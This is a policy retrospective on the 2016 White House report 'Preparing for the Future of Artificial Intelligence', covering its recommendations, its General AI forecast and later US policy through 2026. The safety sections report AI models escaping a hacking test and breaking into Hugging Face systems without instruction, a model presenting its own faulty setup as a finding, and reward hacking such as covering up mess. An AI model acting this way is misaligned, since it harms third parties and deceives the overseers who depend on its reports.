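# The Obama White House's 2016 report "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" in retrospect

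## How the report was made and what it recommended

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* was the first White House report devoted to policy on artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to build computer systems that can do things people need intelligence to do. It came out on 12 October 2016, three months before Barack Obama left office. In about forty pages, the main text surveys the technology, discusses the questions it raised for regulators, employers, courts and armed forces, and makes 23 recommendations.

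The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, led work on the report. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, issued it. John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, directed OSTP and managed the NSTC. In May 2016 OSTP chartered an NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI, and this subcommittee developed the report. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program derives its rules from data. The subcommittee's co-chairs were Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as deputy U.S. chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP, was executive secretary. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including Transportation, Education, the CIA and the National Security Agency,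 as did seven White House offices.

### The consultation

OSTP announced the effort on 3 May with a plan for four public workshops, as Darrow reported in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It eventually held five, each with outside hosts.

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
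| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the livestream of the Washington workshop alone. Most speakers were specialists. Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Jack Balkin and the AI researchers Oren Etzioni and Pedro Domingos among those at Seattle. The organizers chose urban computing, the environment, health and public welfare as themes for the Washington workshop. Wright and Hager, writing for one of the co-hosts,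 noted in *White House OSTP Report* (2016) that all four reappeared in the final report.

Alongside the workshops, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited written comments through its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), or RFI. The RFI, published on 27 June, listed eleven topics, limited responses to 2,000 words and set a deadline of 22 July. OSTP received 161 responses. Felten and Lyons (2016) released them in September and described the respondents as individuals, academics, non-profit organizations and industry.

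By 2016, AI had improved very fast at a few tasks. On a well-known test of identifying what a photograph shows, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, against about 5 percent for people. The subcommittee also cited a study of detecting cancer in lymph node images, in which an AI system had an error rate of 7.5 percent, a pathologist 3.5 percent, and the two together 0.5 percent. But programs that outperformed people at labeling photographs could also identify random noise as a specific object with high confidence. The subcommittee called all of these systems Narrow AI, meaning that each was built for one kind of task. It predicted that General AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, was decades away.

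### The 23 recommendations

The first two recommendations concern uses of AI for the public good. They are that institutions working on social problems should consider partnering with AI researchers, and that federal agencies should release more data that others can use to train AI systems.

Recommendations 3 to 6 deal with the government's own competence, which the subcommittee found very uneven across agencies. The National Institutes of Health had a research budget of more than $30 billion, while the Department of Labor had $14 million. Labor could therefore do little to explore tools such as the "digital tutor" that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had sponsored for Navy recruits. Recruits trained with it often outperformed experts with seven to ten years of experience. The subcommittee wanted agencies to share good practice and consider setting up units like DARPA. It also wanted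 them to bring in technical experts, through temporary exchanges with universities if necessary, and to involve some of them at a senior level when writing rules.

Recommendations 7 to 9, on transport, cover the sharing of safety data, an automated air traffic system and an evolving set of rules for self-driving vehicles and drones. Recommendations 10 to 12 deal with monitoring progress in AI. The subcommittee itself was to report regularly to senior officials on milestones, meaning achievements that could signal a large advance in AI or the approach of General AI. The government was to watch for the same milestones abroad, and companies were to tell the government when one looked near.

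The subcommittee justified research funding (Recommendation 13) on economic grounds. A firm that pays for basic research bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so firms fund too little of it. The subcommittee cited estimates that research spending was a quarter to a half of the level best for growth. Federal spending on unclassified AI research was about $1.1 billion in 2015. Recommendation 14 calls for a study of the AI workforce, including its diversity. Women made up 13.7 percent of participants at one of the largest AI research conferences of 2015. Recommendation 15 calls for a further report on jobs.

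Recommendations 16 to 19 address fairness and safety. Agencies that use AI in consequential decisions about individuals should have evidence that it works and is fair, and should seek the same evidence when they pay for state and local systems. Universities should teach ethics as part of computer science, and the professions should develop AI safety engineering as a discipline. The last four recommendations (20 to 23) cover a strategy for international engagement, research cooperation with other countries, how AI and cybersecurity affect each other, and a policy on autonomous weapons.

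A report of this kind has no legal force, and its recommendations differ in how clearly they define what would count as carrying them out. Recommendation 15 is the firmest. It gives the Executive Office of the President until the end of 2016 to produce a report on automation and jobs. Recommendation 23 also calls for a checkable product, a "single, government-wide policy" on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it assigns the task only to "the U.S. Government" and sets no date. Recommendation 14 assigns a workforce study to named committees, also without a date. Recommendation 1 is the least firm. Under it, private and public institutions "are encouraged to examine whether and how" they can use AI responsibly, which an institution could satisfy just by considering the question. Much of the rest is hard to check because the tasks have no clear end. For example, the Department of Transportation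 was to "continue to develop an evolving framework" for vehicles and drones, with no point at which that work could be judged finished or neglected.

### Regulation, and the case of the automated vehicle

On regulation the subcommittee started from products that already had a regulator, such as cars and aircraft, and considered what ought to change when a manufacturer puts AI into them. Its reasoning goes in steps:

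1. Weigh the risks that AI may reduce alongside the risks that it may add.
2. Where a risk falls under an existing regulatory regime, start by finding out whether the present rules already deal with it.
3. Where they fall short, adapt them.
4. Where the adapted rules would raise the cost of compliance or slow down useful inventions, look for ways to lower that burden without harm to safety or fair competition.

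The report used automated vehicles as its worked example. Tens of thousands of people died on American roads each year, and experts expected automated vehicles to eventually be safer than human drivers. But the software might also handle badly some situations that people handle well. Programmers have no concise description of driving to work from. Traffic laws are not enough, because a skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid a collision or get past a double-parked car.

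Such situations are individually rare, which is why safety is so hard to show. Human driving in the United States produced roughly one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so a system that matches it must handle a great many unusual situations without failing. Machine learning makes this harder, because developers can be more confident about a case when the training data include a similar one, and rare cases are scarce in any data. A short calculation, which the subcommittee did not make, shows how much driving would be needed. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). At the average human rate, that chance drops to 5 percent only after about 300 million miles. A developer would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its vehicle is safer than the human average.

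Records of nonfatal incidents would help, since these incidents accumulate faster than deaths. Commercial airlines shared such records, but the car industry had no comparable system, and states and localities collected the data in different ways or not at all. The report therefore recommended data sharing.

The subcommittee could cite the Department of Transportation's recent work as an example of the remaining steps. Existing vehicle safety standards and the power to recall dangerous vehicles stayed in force. In September 2016 the department added guidance with a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for the states. It also explained how it could interpret current rules flexibly and grant limited exemptions so that companies could test unusual designs, and it discussed new powers it might later seek. When Obama presented the guidance, he spoke of asking manufacturers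 to sign the checklist and added that "regulation can go too far." The aviation regulator had taken a similar approach to drones in August. It allowed commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only by day, at no more than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. It planned to relax those limits as it learned from experience how to do so safely.

The procedure works well for cars and drones because each already had an agency with rules to adapt. It has no step for a risk that no existing regulations cover, and it would give a regulator facing such a risk little beyond the advice to weigh both sides.

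In the chapter's best-known sentence, the subcommittee reported a general consensus among those who answered the RFI that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time." The American Action Forum, a think tank that had sent in its own response, quoted the words as the administration's view and welcomed the agreement. The mistake is understandable, since the four steps lead to a similar conclusion. Still, the 161 respondents were self-selected and had less than four weeks to write, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public, or even experts in general, wanted.

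Obama expressed this attitude in an interview with *Wired*, published online on the same day as the report. He had guest-edited the magazine's November issue and, according to MIT News, chose to discuss AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. Nextgov's *Obama on How We'll Embrace Self-Driving Cars* (2016) quotes him as saying that "early in a technology, a thousand flowers should bloom," and that the government should have "a relatively light touch" while investing heavily in research. The "thousand flowers" phrase does not appear in the report. Futurism's *Obama* (2016) quotes him as adding that as technologies mature, the government "needs to be involved a little bit more," so that regulations reflect a broad set of values.

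### Bias without a biased programmer

In its chapter on fairness and safety, the subcommittee disputes the common belief that an algorithm treats a group badly only if its developers, knowingly or not, are prejudiced against that group. It uses a counterexample from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Some online services require real names and use a trained model to catch false ones. People who invent a name often choose a fanciful one, so the model may learn that a first name occurring only once in the data is probably false. This rule is useful across the whole population. But if a small ethnic minority has its own first names, those names will occur only once far more often because fewer people share them, and the service will turn away real people or cancel their accounts.

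In an invented example, 9,900 of 10,000 genuine users belong to the majority and 100 to the minority, and each group draws evenly on 500 first names. Each majority name then has about twenty bearers, and almost none is unique. A member of the minority has a unique name with probability (499/500)^99, or about 82 percent. The groups differ only in size, since they have the same variety of names and the model applies the same rule to both. The rule misclassifies fewer than 1 percent of genuine users overall, so it looks excellent on paper. Hardt's 2014 essay, *How big data is unfair*, reproduced at downes.ca, argues that a classifier that is accurate for the majority but no better than a coin toss for minorities is blatantly unfair, whatever its overall score.

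In one case, a photo-captioning program had labeled pictures of some dark-skinned people "gorilla", although it had tested well on photographs overall. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued at the Pittsburgh workshop that developers should list many possible bad outcomes and write special tests for each. Such tests would have caught the captions if someone had thought to list that error. The subcommittee also wanted ethics to be taught, but held that good intentions do little without the technical means to act on them.

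### The companion documents

The National Science and Technology Council set out research priorities in a separate document, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The subcommittee had asked the group that coordinates federal computing research to produce it in June, and a task force led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of the intelligence agencies' research arm wrote it. The White House released the plan together with the report, though the council's covering letter is dated 13 October, a day later. The plan sets out seven strategies for federally funded work: long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and legal implications, safety and security, shared data sets, standards and benchmarks, and a better understanding of the workforce. It makes two modest recommendations, a framework to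 coordinate the research, which was not the specific job of any existing interagency group, and a study of how to sustain a healthy research workforce.

The report on jobs, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed on 20 December, within the deadline set by recommendation 15. Staff from five White House offices, including the Council of Economic Advisers, wrote it. They found estimates that automation threatened anywhere from 9 to 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two. For comparison, they noted that closing or shrinking businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of jobs every three months, while others created slightly more. The threatened jobs were mostly those of lower-paid and less-educated workers, so the staff expected inequality to grow unless policy changed. They proposed investing in AI, educating and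 training people for the jobs it would leave or create, and supporting workers during the transition with measures such as stronger unemployment insurance. The range of estimates was too wide to be of much use for planning, and the White House's announcement, also titled *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), acknowledged that the evidence did not allow specific predictions. It did name drivers and cashiers as people whose work would probably change or disappear.

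## What the report said about safety and General AI, and how it has held up

The National Science and Technology Council made a bolder forecast about General AI than White House staff later made about jobs. In the report's cover letter, Holdren and Megan Smith, the U.S. chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The main text puts General AI "at least decades" away and presents this estimate as the consensus of private-sector experts and the view of the council's Committee on Technology.

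### The argument on superintelligence

The fear is that a machine could become intelligent enough to design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far beyond human understanding or control. If these machines also ran critical systems, people could lose control of their future or even die out. The subcommittee called this vision dystopian and noted that it had long been a theme of science fiction. It contrasted this with the view of many researchers that AI systems would become helpers and teammates, designed to work safely. That view describes what everyone wants but gives no reason to expect it. A footnote adds that machine intelligence might keep growing gradually after it passes the human level, which would take longer but still lead to machines more intelligent than people.

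The Committee on Technology gave its assessment in a single paragraph. With the date supplied from the page before, the argument runs:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The best way to prepare for distant risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
3. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies whether or not the fears are justified.
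4. So the fears should have little effect on current policy.

The argument has a reasonable form, which decision theorists call the sure-thing principle. For example, someone who would take an umbrella whether or not it rains doesn't need a forecast. The argument succeeds only if its premises are true.

### The 20-year forecast

The cover letter's 20-year forecast runs to October 2036, so about half of that period is left. But the subcommittee's own evidence showed that the forecast was already too confident in 2016. In the footnote supporting "at least decades", expert estimates range from 2030 to centuries away, and 2030 was only 14 years off.

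The subcommittee also cited a survey that fits badly with the cover letter. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported answers from 170 of the 549 people they invited in 2012 and 2013. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents were asked to assume that no major disruption held science back. Their median dates were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent.

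A straight line between the 10 percent and 50 percent dates gives a rough figure for 2036. For all respondents, 14 of the 18 years from 2022 to 2040 will have passed by then, so the chance is 10 + 40 × 14/18, or about 41 percent. The same sum for each group gives:

| Group | Answers | 10% date | 50% date | Rough chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 31% |
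| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 31% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 28% |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |

People committed to building general AI were the largest group and raised the total. But even the figure for the most-cited authors was 28 percent, which is too high to be called "very unlikely" in any ordinary sense.

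The comparison is loose. "Most human professions" is a lower bar than the full range of cognitive tasks in the report's definition of General AI, although many professions also need manual skill. Fewer than a third of those invited replied, and two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted. AI Impacts, a research group that later put a similar question to experts, asked for the forecast in three ways because it expected the wording to affect the answers.

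The subcommittee had its own reason to discount such surveys: the field's forecasting record. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most expected General AI within 20 years. Another review found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. This record is an equally good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that General AI is near or sure that it is far away.

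There is no longer a consensus in the private sector that General AI is "at least decades" away. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of very fast progress by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, notes that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted General AI within five years, though company heads have an interest in sounding confident about their products.

The same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its estimates on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually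 all tasks, which is a higher standard than General AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the work.

These forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In the summer of 2026, however, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up they went on to infer from METR's estimate that November.

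The best evidence on the other side comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tried to have AI models do its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged six models by the standard Epoch applies to its employees, on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none of the six met the standard.

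So General AI in the report's sense had not arrived by late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". A jagged system is strong at some tasks and weak at others, so it doesn't meet a definition that requires the full range. But Epoch's results describe only current systems, and the cover letter's forecast covers another ten years. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

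The cover letter's 20-year forecast runs until 2036 and has not been refuted, but it looks unlikely to hold. General AI could arrive eight years later than the AI Futures Project predicts and the cover letter would still be wrong.

### Three ways to see it coming

The subcommittee asked researchers how the government could tell that General AI was approaching, and the answers fell into three kinds.

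Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden until one system could handle a wide range of loosely structured tasks. Their example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Much of this broadening has happened in office work. The models that Epoch tested write code, analyze data, draw charts and plan experiments, though they do better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that call for judgment. The robot is a poor gauge of this broadening because General AI is about cognitive tasks, while a cleaning robot also needs good hands. General AI could therefore arrive before a robot that can clean a bathroom.

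Other researchers looked for a single method that could do what had previously taken several. The report borrows Pedro Domingos's division of AI researchers into five "tribes", which relied on symbolic logic, structures inspired by the brain, evolution, probability and analogy. The subcommittee thought that each narrow application needed its own methods, which made it "infeasible" to generalize from any one of them. Events have refuted this more clearly than anything else in the report. Developers trained ever larger neural networks on one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text. With further training, the same networks write software, translate and find security flaws. A footnote warns that it is "tempting but incorrect" to extrapolate from skill at one task to much broader abilities. That was sound advice about chess, but text prediction turned out to be an exception.

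The third answer was progress on specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. The subcommittee imagined a model that, having learned to translate English into Spanish, could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Current chatbots can do all of these without separate training for each.

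The milestones, apart from the robot, were well chosen as signals of a large advance. They were less useful for judging how close General AI is, because researchers can agree that a model has passed two of them and still disagree about how much further there is to go.

In 2016 academics and company laboratories did most basic AI research and regularly published it. The subcommittee warned that if competition made companies more secretive, monitoring could become more difficult and public concern could grow. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace shows the difficulty. The central figure was about double the historical rate, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, a range wide enough to change the forecast by years.

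AI companies have begun to let some outsiders assess their work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes how METR and three other organizations examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (whether they act as their developers intend). This helps, but OpenAI decides which organizations to invite.

### From the laboratory to the open world

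The advice to prepare for distant risks by working on present ones depends on choosing the right present problems, and the subcommittee chose well. In the chapter on safety, it said that developers should not deploy a system unless they have justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. It saw the main obstacle as the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world", where a system meets objects and situations that its designers did not foresee.

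To make this concrete, the subcommittee quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper of the same year. Its first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop and now runs Anthropic. The paper uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- Negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone.
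- Reward hacking. Developers train the robot by rewarding it when it sees no mess, so it switches off its cameras or covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a stray cellphone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would be a good check, but too costly to make often.
- Safe exploration. Trying out new ways to mop is fine, unless one of them involves an electrical outlet.
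- Distributional shift. Habits that the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

In each of these cases, the robot does what its training encouraged, which differs from what people wanted. The robot need not be superintelligent or malicious for this to happen. The subcommittee attributed the problem to a lack of common sense, on which researchers were making slow progress. That diagnosis has held up less well than the list of problems. Any current chatbot can explain why a wet mop should stay away from an outlet, but the problems remain.

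An incident at OpenAI shows several of them at once. The company was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced so that the test would show their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The break-in was both a side effect that reached another company and an exploratory step with bad consequences. In the report, developers decide when a system is ready for the open world, but these models got out on their own while OpenAI was still testing how dangerous they were.

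Oversight has also become a practical burden. When GPT-6 Astra presented its own faulty setup as a discovery, it took a person who understood the experiment to notice. Hong and colleagues point out that someone must evaluate and fix each such mistake, which uses up some of the time the model saves.

As a remedy, the subcommittee proposed connecting AI with the older field of safety engineering. It described engineering disciplines as starting with talented amateurs who work by intuition, then moving to skilled practitioners who use rules of thumb, and finally to trained professionals who work from established theory. It said AI in 2016 was still "as much art as science". AI practitioners could learn several things from builders of aircraft and power plants, including how to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

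Ten years later, companies have taken up the idea, though mostly as an aim. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards by stage: sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. The subcommittee had treated safety mainly as a condition for deploying a finished system, whereas OpenAI now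 wants developers to start making the case for safety during training, which makes sense now that a system has escaped from a test.

### Would the same policies do either way?

The weakest premise is that policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears are justified. Suppose a safeguard would help only if the fears are right. Adopting it now is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the fears are right and that waiting would be too late, is greater than its cost. When General AI is many decades away, that chance is close to zero for nearly any safeguard, because there will be time to act later. Worried and unworried governments would then adopt almost the same policies. The premise therefore depends on the forecast, and it weakens as General AI gets closer.

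The survey gives some idea of the size of p in 2016. The subcommittee reported the survey's forecast dates but left out its question about consequences. On average, respondents put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely bad for humanity, an "existential catastrophe", at 18 percent. The most-cited authors put it at 8 percent. Multiplying these figures by the rough chances of arrival by 2036 gives about 7 percent and 2 percent. The calculation is only a rough estimate because it mixes medians with means and assumes that an early arrival is no more dangerous than a late one, but governments spend heavily on less likely disasters.

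Even a government that thought superintelligence impossible would want AI models tested before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Any government would want to know this before the public got access. Fears about superintelligence mainly affect what the tests look for, such as whether a model is trying to evade its overseers, which would be pointless to check in a photo-labeling program.

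Recommendation 12 asks companies to keep the government informed of their progress, which is about right if the stakes are ordinary. But if a model could be dangerous before its release, officials need to hear about it during training, and they need to be able to rely on more than the company's goodwill.

Agreed limits on how capable AI may become are different because, if the fears are unfounded, they delay useful inventions and protect nobody. OpenAI now proposes such limits. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, and the limits would move as confidence in safety grew, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the site ai-today.org. The exact threshold is undecided. The proposal makes sense only as a response to the fears that the committee set aside.

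The committee can fairly reply that it spoke only of the near to medium term and allowed that prudence required "some attention" to harmful superintelligence. It also called for monitoring, long-term research and a mature field of safety engineering, which is much of what a worried government could usefully have done at the time. No AI system in 2016 required more than this. None was capable enough for a cap on capability to restrict it, and nobody could have written a useful test for a model that escapes from its test environment.

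At least one critic wanted more from the report even then. Six weeks after it came out, Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, published *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016). He objected to a remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing, and thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that because minds have a physical basis, technology would eventually produce better ones. Wealth would then buy intelligence and intelligence would bring more wealth, until ordinary people could no longer follow the most important policy discussions.

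Hibbard gave no dates, so we cannot yet tell who was right about the distant future. He also suspected, without offering evidence, that the authors knew better and did not want to alarm the public. His point about policy is stronger. The report calls for open data, and for transparency when federal grants pay for state and local systems that make decisions about individuals. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems, and he blamed the report's weaker recommendations on the underestimate. He accepted that openness could help people build harmful AI, but said governments should search for powerful AI systems as they already search for nuclear and biological weapons. That may be too optimistic, since software is easier to hide than a reactor. But people could already ask for transparency about advanced systems in 2016, and in 2026 OpenAI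 itself asks governments for a common framework on the transparency of frontier laboratories.

The committee's conclusion was thus reasonable for the systems it knew, so long as somebody revised it when the outlook changed. The report only partly provides for this, because senior officials would hear about milestones but it does not suggest how they should respond.

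## What later administrations kept, changed and dropped

The report came out exactly 100 days before Donald Trump took office, so most of its recommendations fell to officials who had no part in writing them. Later governments did many of the things it recommended, but this is weak evidence that they were following it. For example, any government with a growing number of automated cars on its roads will want to know when they crash. In the table, "carried out" therefore means that officials did what the report recommended and linked their work to it. "Adopted later" means that a government did something similar for its own reasons.

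| Recommendation | What happened | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: share vehicle safety data | Voluntary pooling by carmakers, then compulsory crash reports | 2018, 2021 | Adopted later |
| 10: report on milestones | Apparently no public report on them | – | Dropped, at least in public |
| 12: companies keep government informed | Compulsory reports, then voluntary access to models | 2023, 2026 | Adopted later |
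| 13: more money for basic research | Modest growth | By 2022 | Adopted later |
| 14: study the AI workforce and its diversity | Apparently no such study; Trump ended federal diversity programs | 2025 | Dropped |
| 15: report on AI and jobs | White House staff published it | 20 December 2016 | Carried out |
| 16: check AI used in decisions about individuals | Binding rules for agencies, later loosened | 2024, 2025 | Adopted later |
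| 20: international strategy | A strategy centered on exports and rivalry with China | July 2025 | Adopted later, with a new aim |
| 23: one policy on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon revised its own rules | January 2023 | Dropped |

The October report's one clear success, the jobs report that followed it, is weak evidence of its influence. The Executive Office of the President presented the jobs report as a follow-up, but Holdren and Smith had already announced it in the October report's cover letter, so the White House was recommending something it planned to do anyway. The Trump administration showed little interest in it. In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, Trump's Treasury secretary, said that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and "not even on our radar screen."

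### The research plan and the money

For two years the first Trump administration had no national plan for AI. OSTP had no Senate-confirmed director until January 2019. In May 2018 the White House met with companies and set up a Select Committee on AI, made up of senior officials. The subcommittee that had written the 2016 report continued to work under it. In February 2019 Trump signed his first executive order on AI, number 13859, which directed agencies to prioritize AI research, open up their data and computing power, and train workers. The 2016 documents had included the same aims, but the order justified them by the need to keep America ahead of other countries and provided no new money.

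Later administrations most clearly built on the companion research plan. In June 2019 the Select Committee published what it called an update of the 2016 plan. It kept all seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry. The Biden administration's edition of May 2023 kept those eight and added a ninth, on international cooperation. Some of the people involved in 2016 also worked for later administrations. Lynne Parker, who had co-led the 2016 task force, joined Trump's OSTP in 2018 and later became the first director of the National AI Initiative Office.

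Through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which the U.S. Code dates to 1 January 2021, Congress created a permanent White House office to coordinate AI research, close to what the 2016 plan had recommended. The act also required a research plan, with a new edition at least every three years. A later president can revoke an executive order alone but would need Congress to repeal the act.

Recommendation 13 is harder to judge because the government changed what it counted. The report's figure of $1.1 billion for 2015 covered all unclassified research on "AI-related technologies", including the military's. Later budgets reported non-defense AI research separately. In February 2020 the White House promised to double this non-defense spending, then about $1 billion, by 2022. Stanford University's AI Index put the 2022 total at $1.7 billion.

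Prices rose by about 23 percent between 2015 and 2022, so $1.1 billion in 2015 was equal to about $1.36 billion in 2022 dollars. By this measure, spending grew by about a quarter after inflation, or roughly 3 percent a year. True growth was probably higher, since the later figure leaves out military research. It was still far less than the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, wanted. In 2021 the commission called for $32 billion a year by 2026.

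Trump's largest research initiative since then is the Genesis Mission, which he created by executive order on 24 November 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). The order required the Department of Energy to build a platform that uses AI to speed up science. This is mostly research with AI, whereas the subcommittee was worried about too little basic research on AI itself.

### Regulation, and the turn against state laws

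The Trump White House gave the fullest restatement of the report's regulatory reasoning. In November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, sent agencies guidance on regulating AI in the private sector. Like the subcommittee, OMB told them to start from existing rules, to weigh the risks of AI against those of whatever it would replace, and to avoid needless burdens. It also limited the guidance to narrow AI, leaving out General AI.

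OMB's guidance probably resembles the report because both drew on the same older practice, rather than because OMB copied the report. Since 1993, an executive order issued by Bill Clinton has required agencies to identify the problem, consider alternatives to regulation and compare costs with benefits, and OMB's guidance refers to that order. Officials serving under either party will tend to produce the same steps when they apply this routine to a new technology.

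OMB leaned further against regulation than the 2016 report. It warned agencies against a "precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard, and suggested pilot programs and voluntary standards as alternatives to rules. In 2016 the Department of Transportation wanted consistent rules for automated vehicles but left states room to experiment, while OMB pointed out that agencies could sometimes use their powers against inconsistent or burdensome state laws.

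Trump went much further in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. He argued that 50 sets of state rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models (Federal Register, 2025). He gave the example of a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might make models produce false results. In the order, he set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

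The 2025 order reverses the approach of Recommendation 17, in which the subcommittee wanted agencies to use federal grants to get evidence that state AI systems were fair. Under the order, a state could lose federal money because of a law meant to make AI fairer.

In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws. It also advised against creating a new federal regulator, preferring to leave AI to existing agencies. The subcommittee had also turned to existing regulators in 2016, but only as a starting point. Removing state laws before federal ones replace them can leave a risk unregulated.

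### Cars, drones and crash reports

In September 2017 the Department of Transportation replaced the guidance on automated vehicles that the report had presented as an example. The department turned the 15-point safety assessment into a voluntary list of 12 points, dropped privacy and ethics, and shortened "data recording and sharing" to "data recording."

Data sharing returned in a different form in 2018, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and several carmakers began pooling data on driver-assistance systems. They modeled the partnership on the airlines' arrangement, which the subcommittee had also used as its example. In June 2021 NHTSA went beyond Recommendation 7 and ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, saying it wanted to find safety defects quickly. It relaxed the order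 in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and no longer requiring them to report some minor ones.

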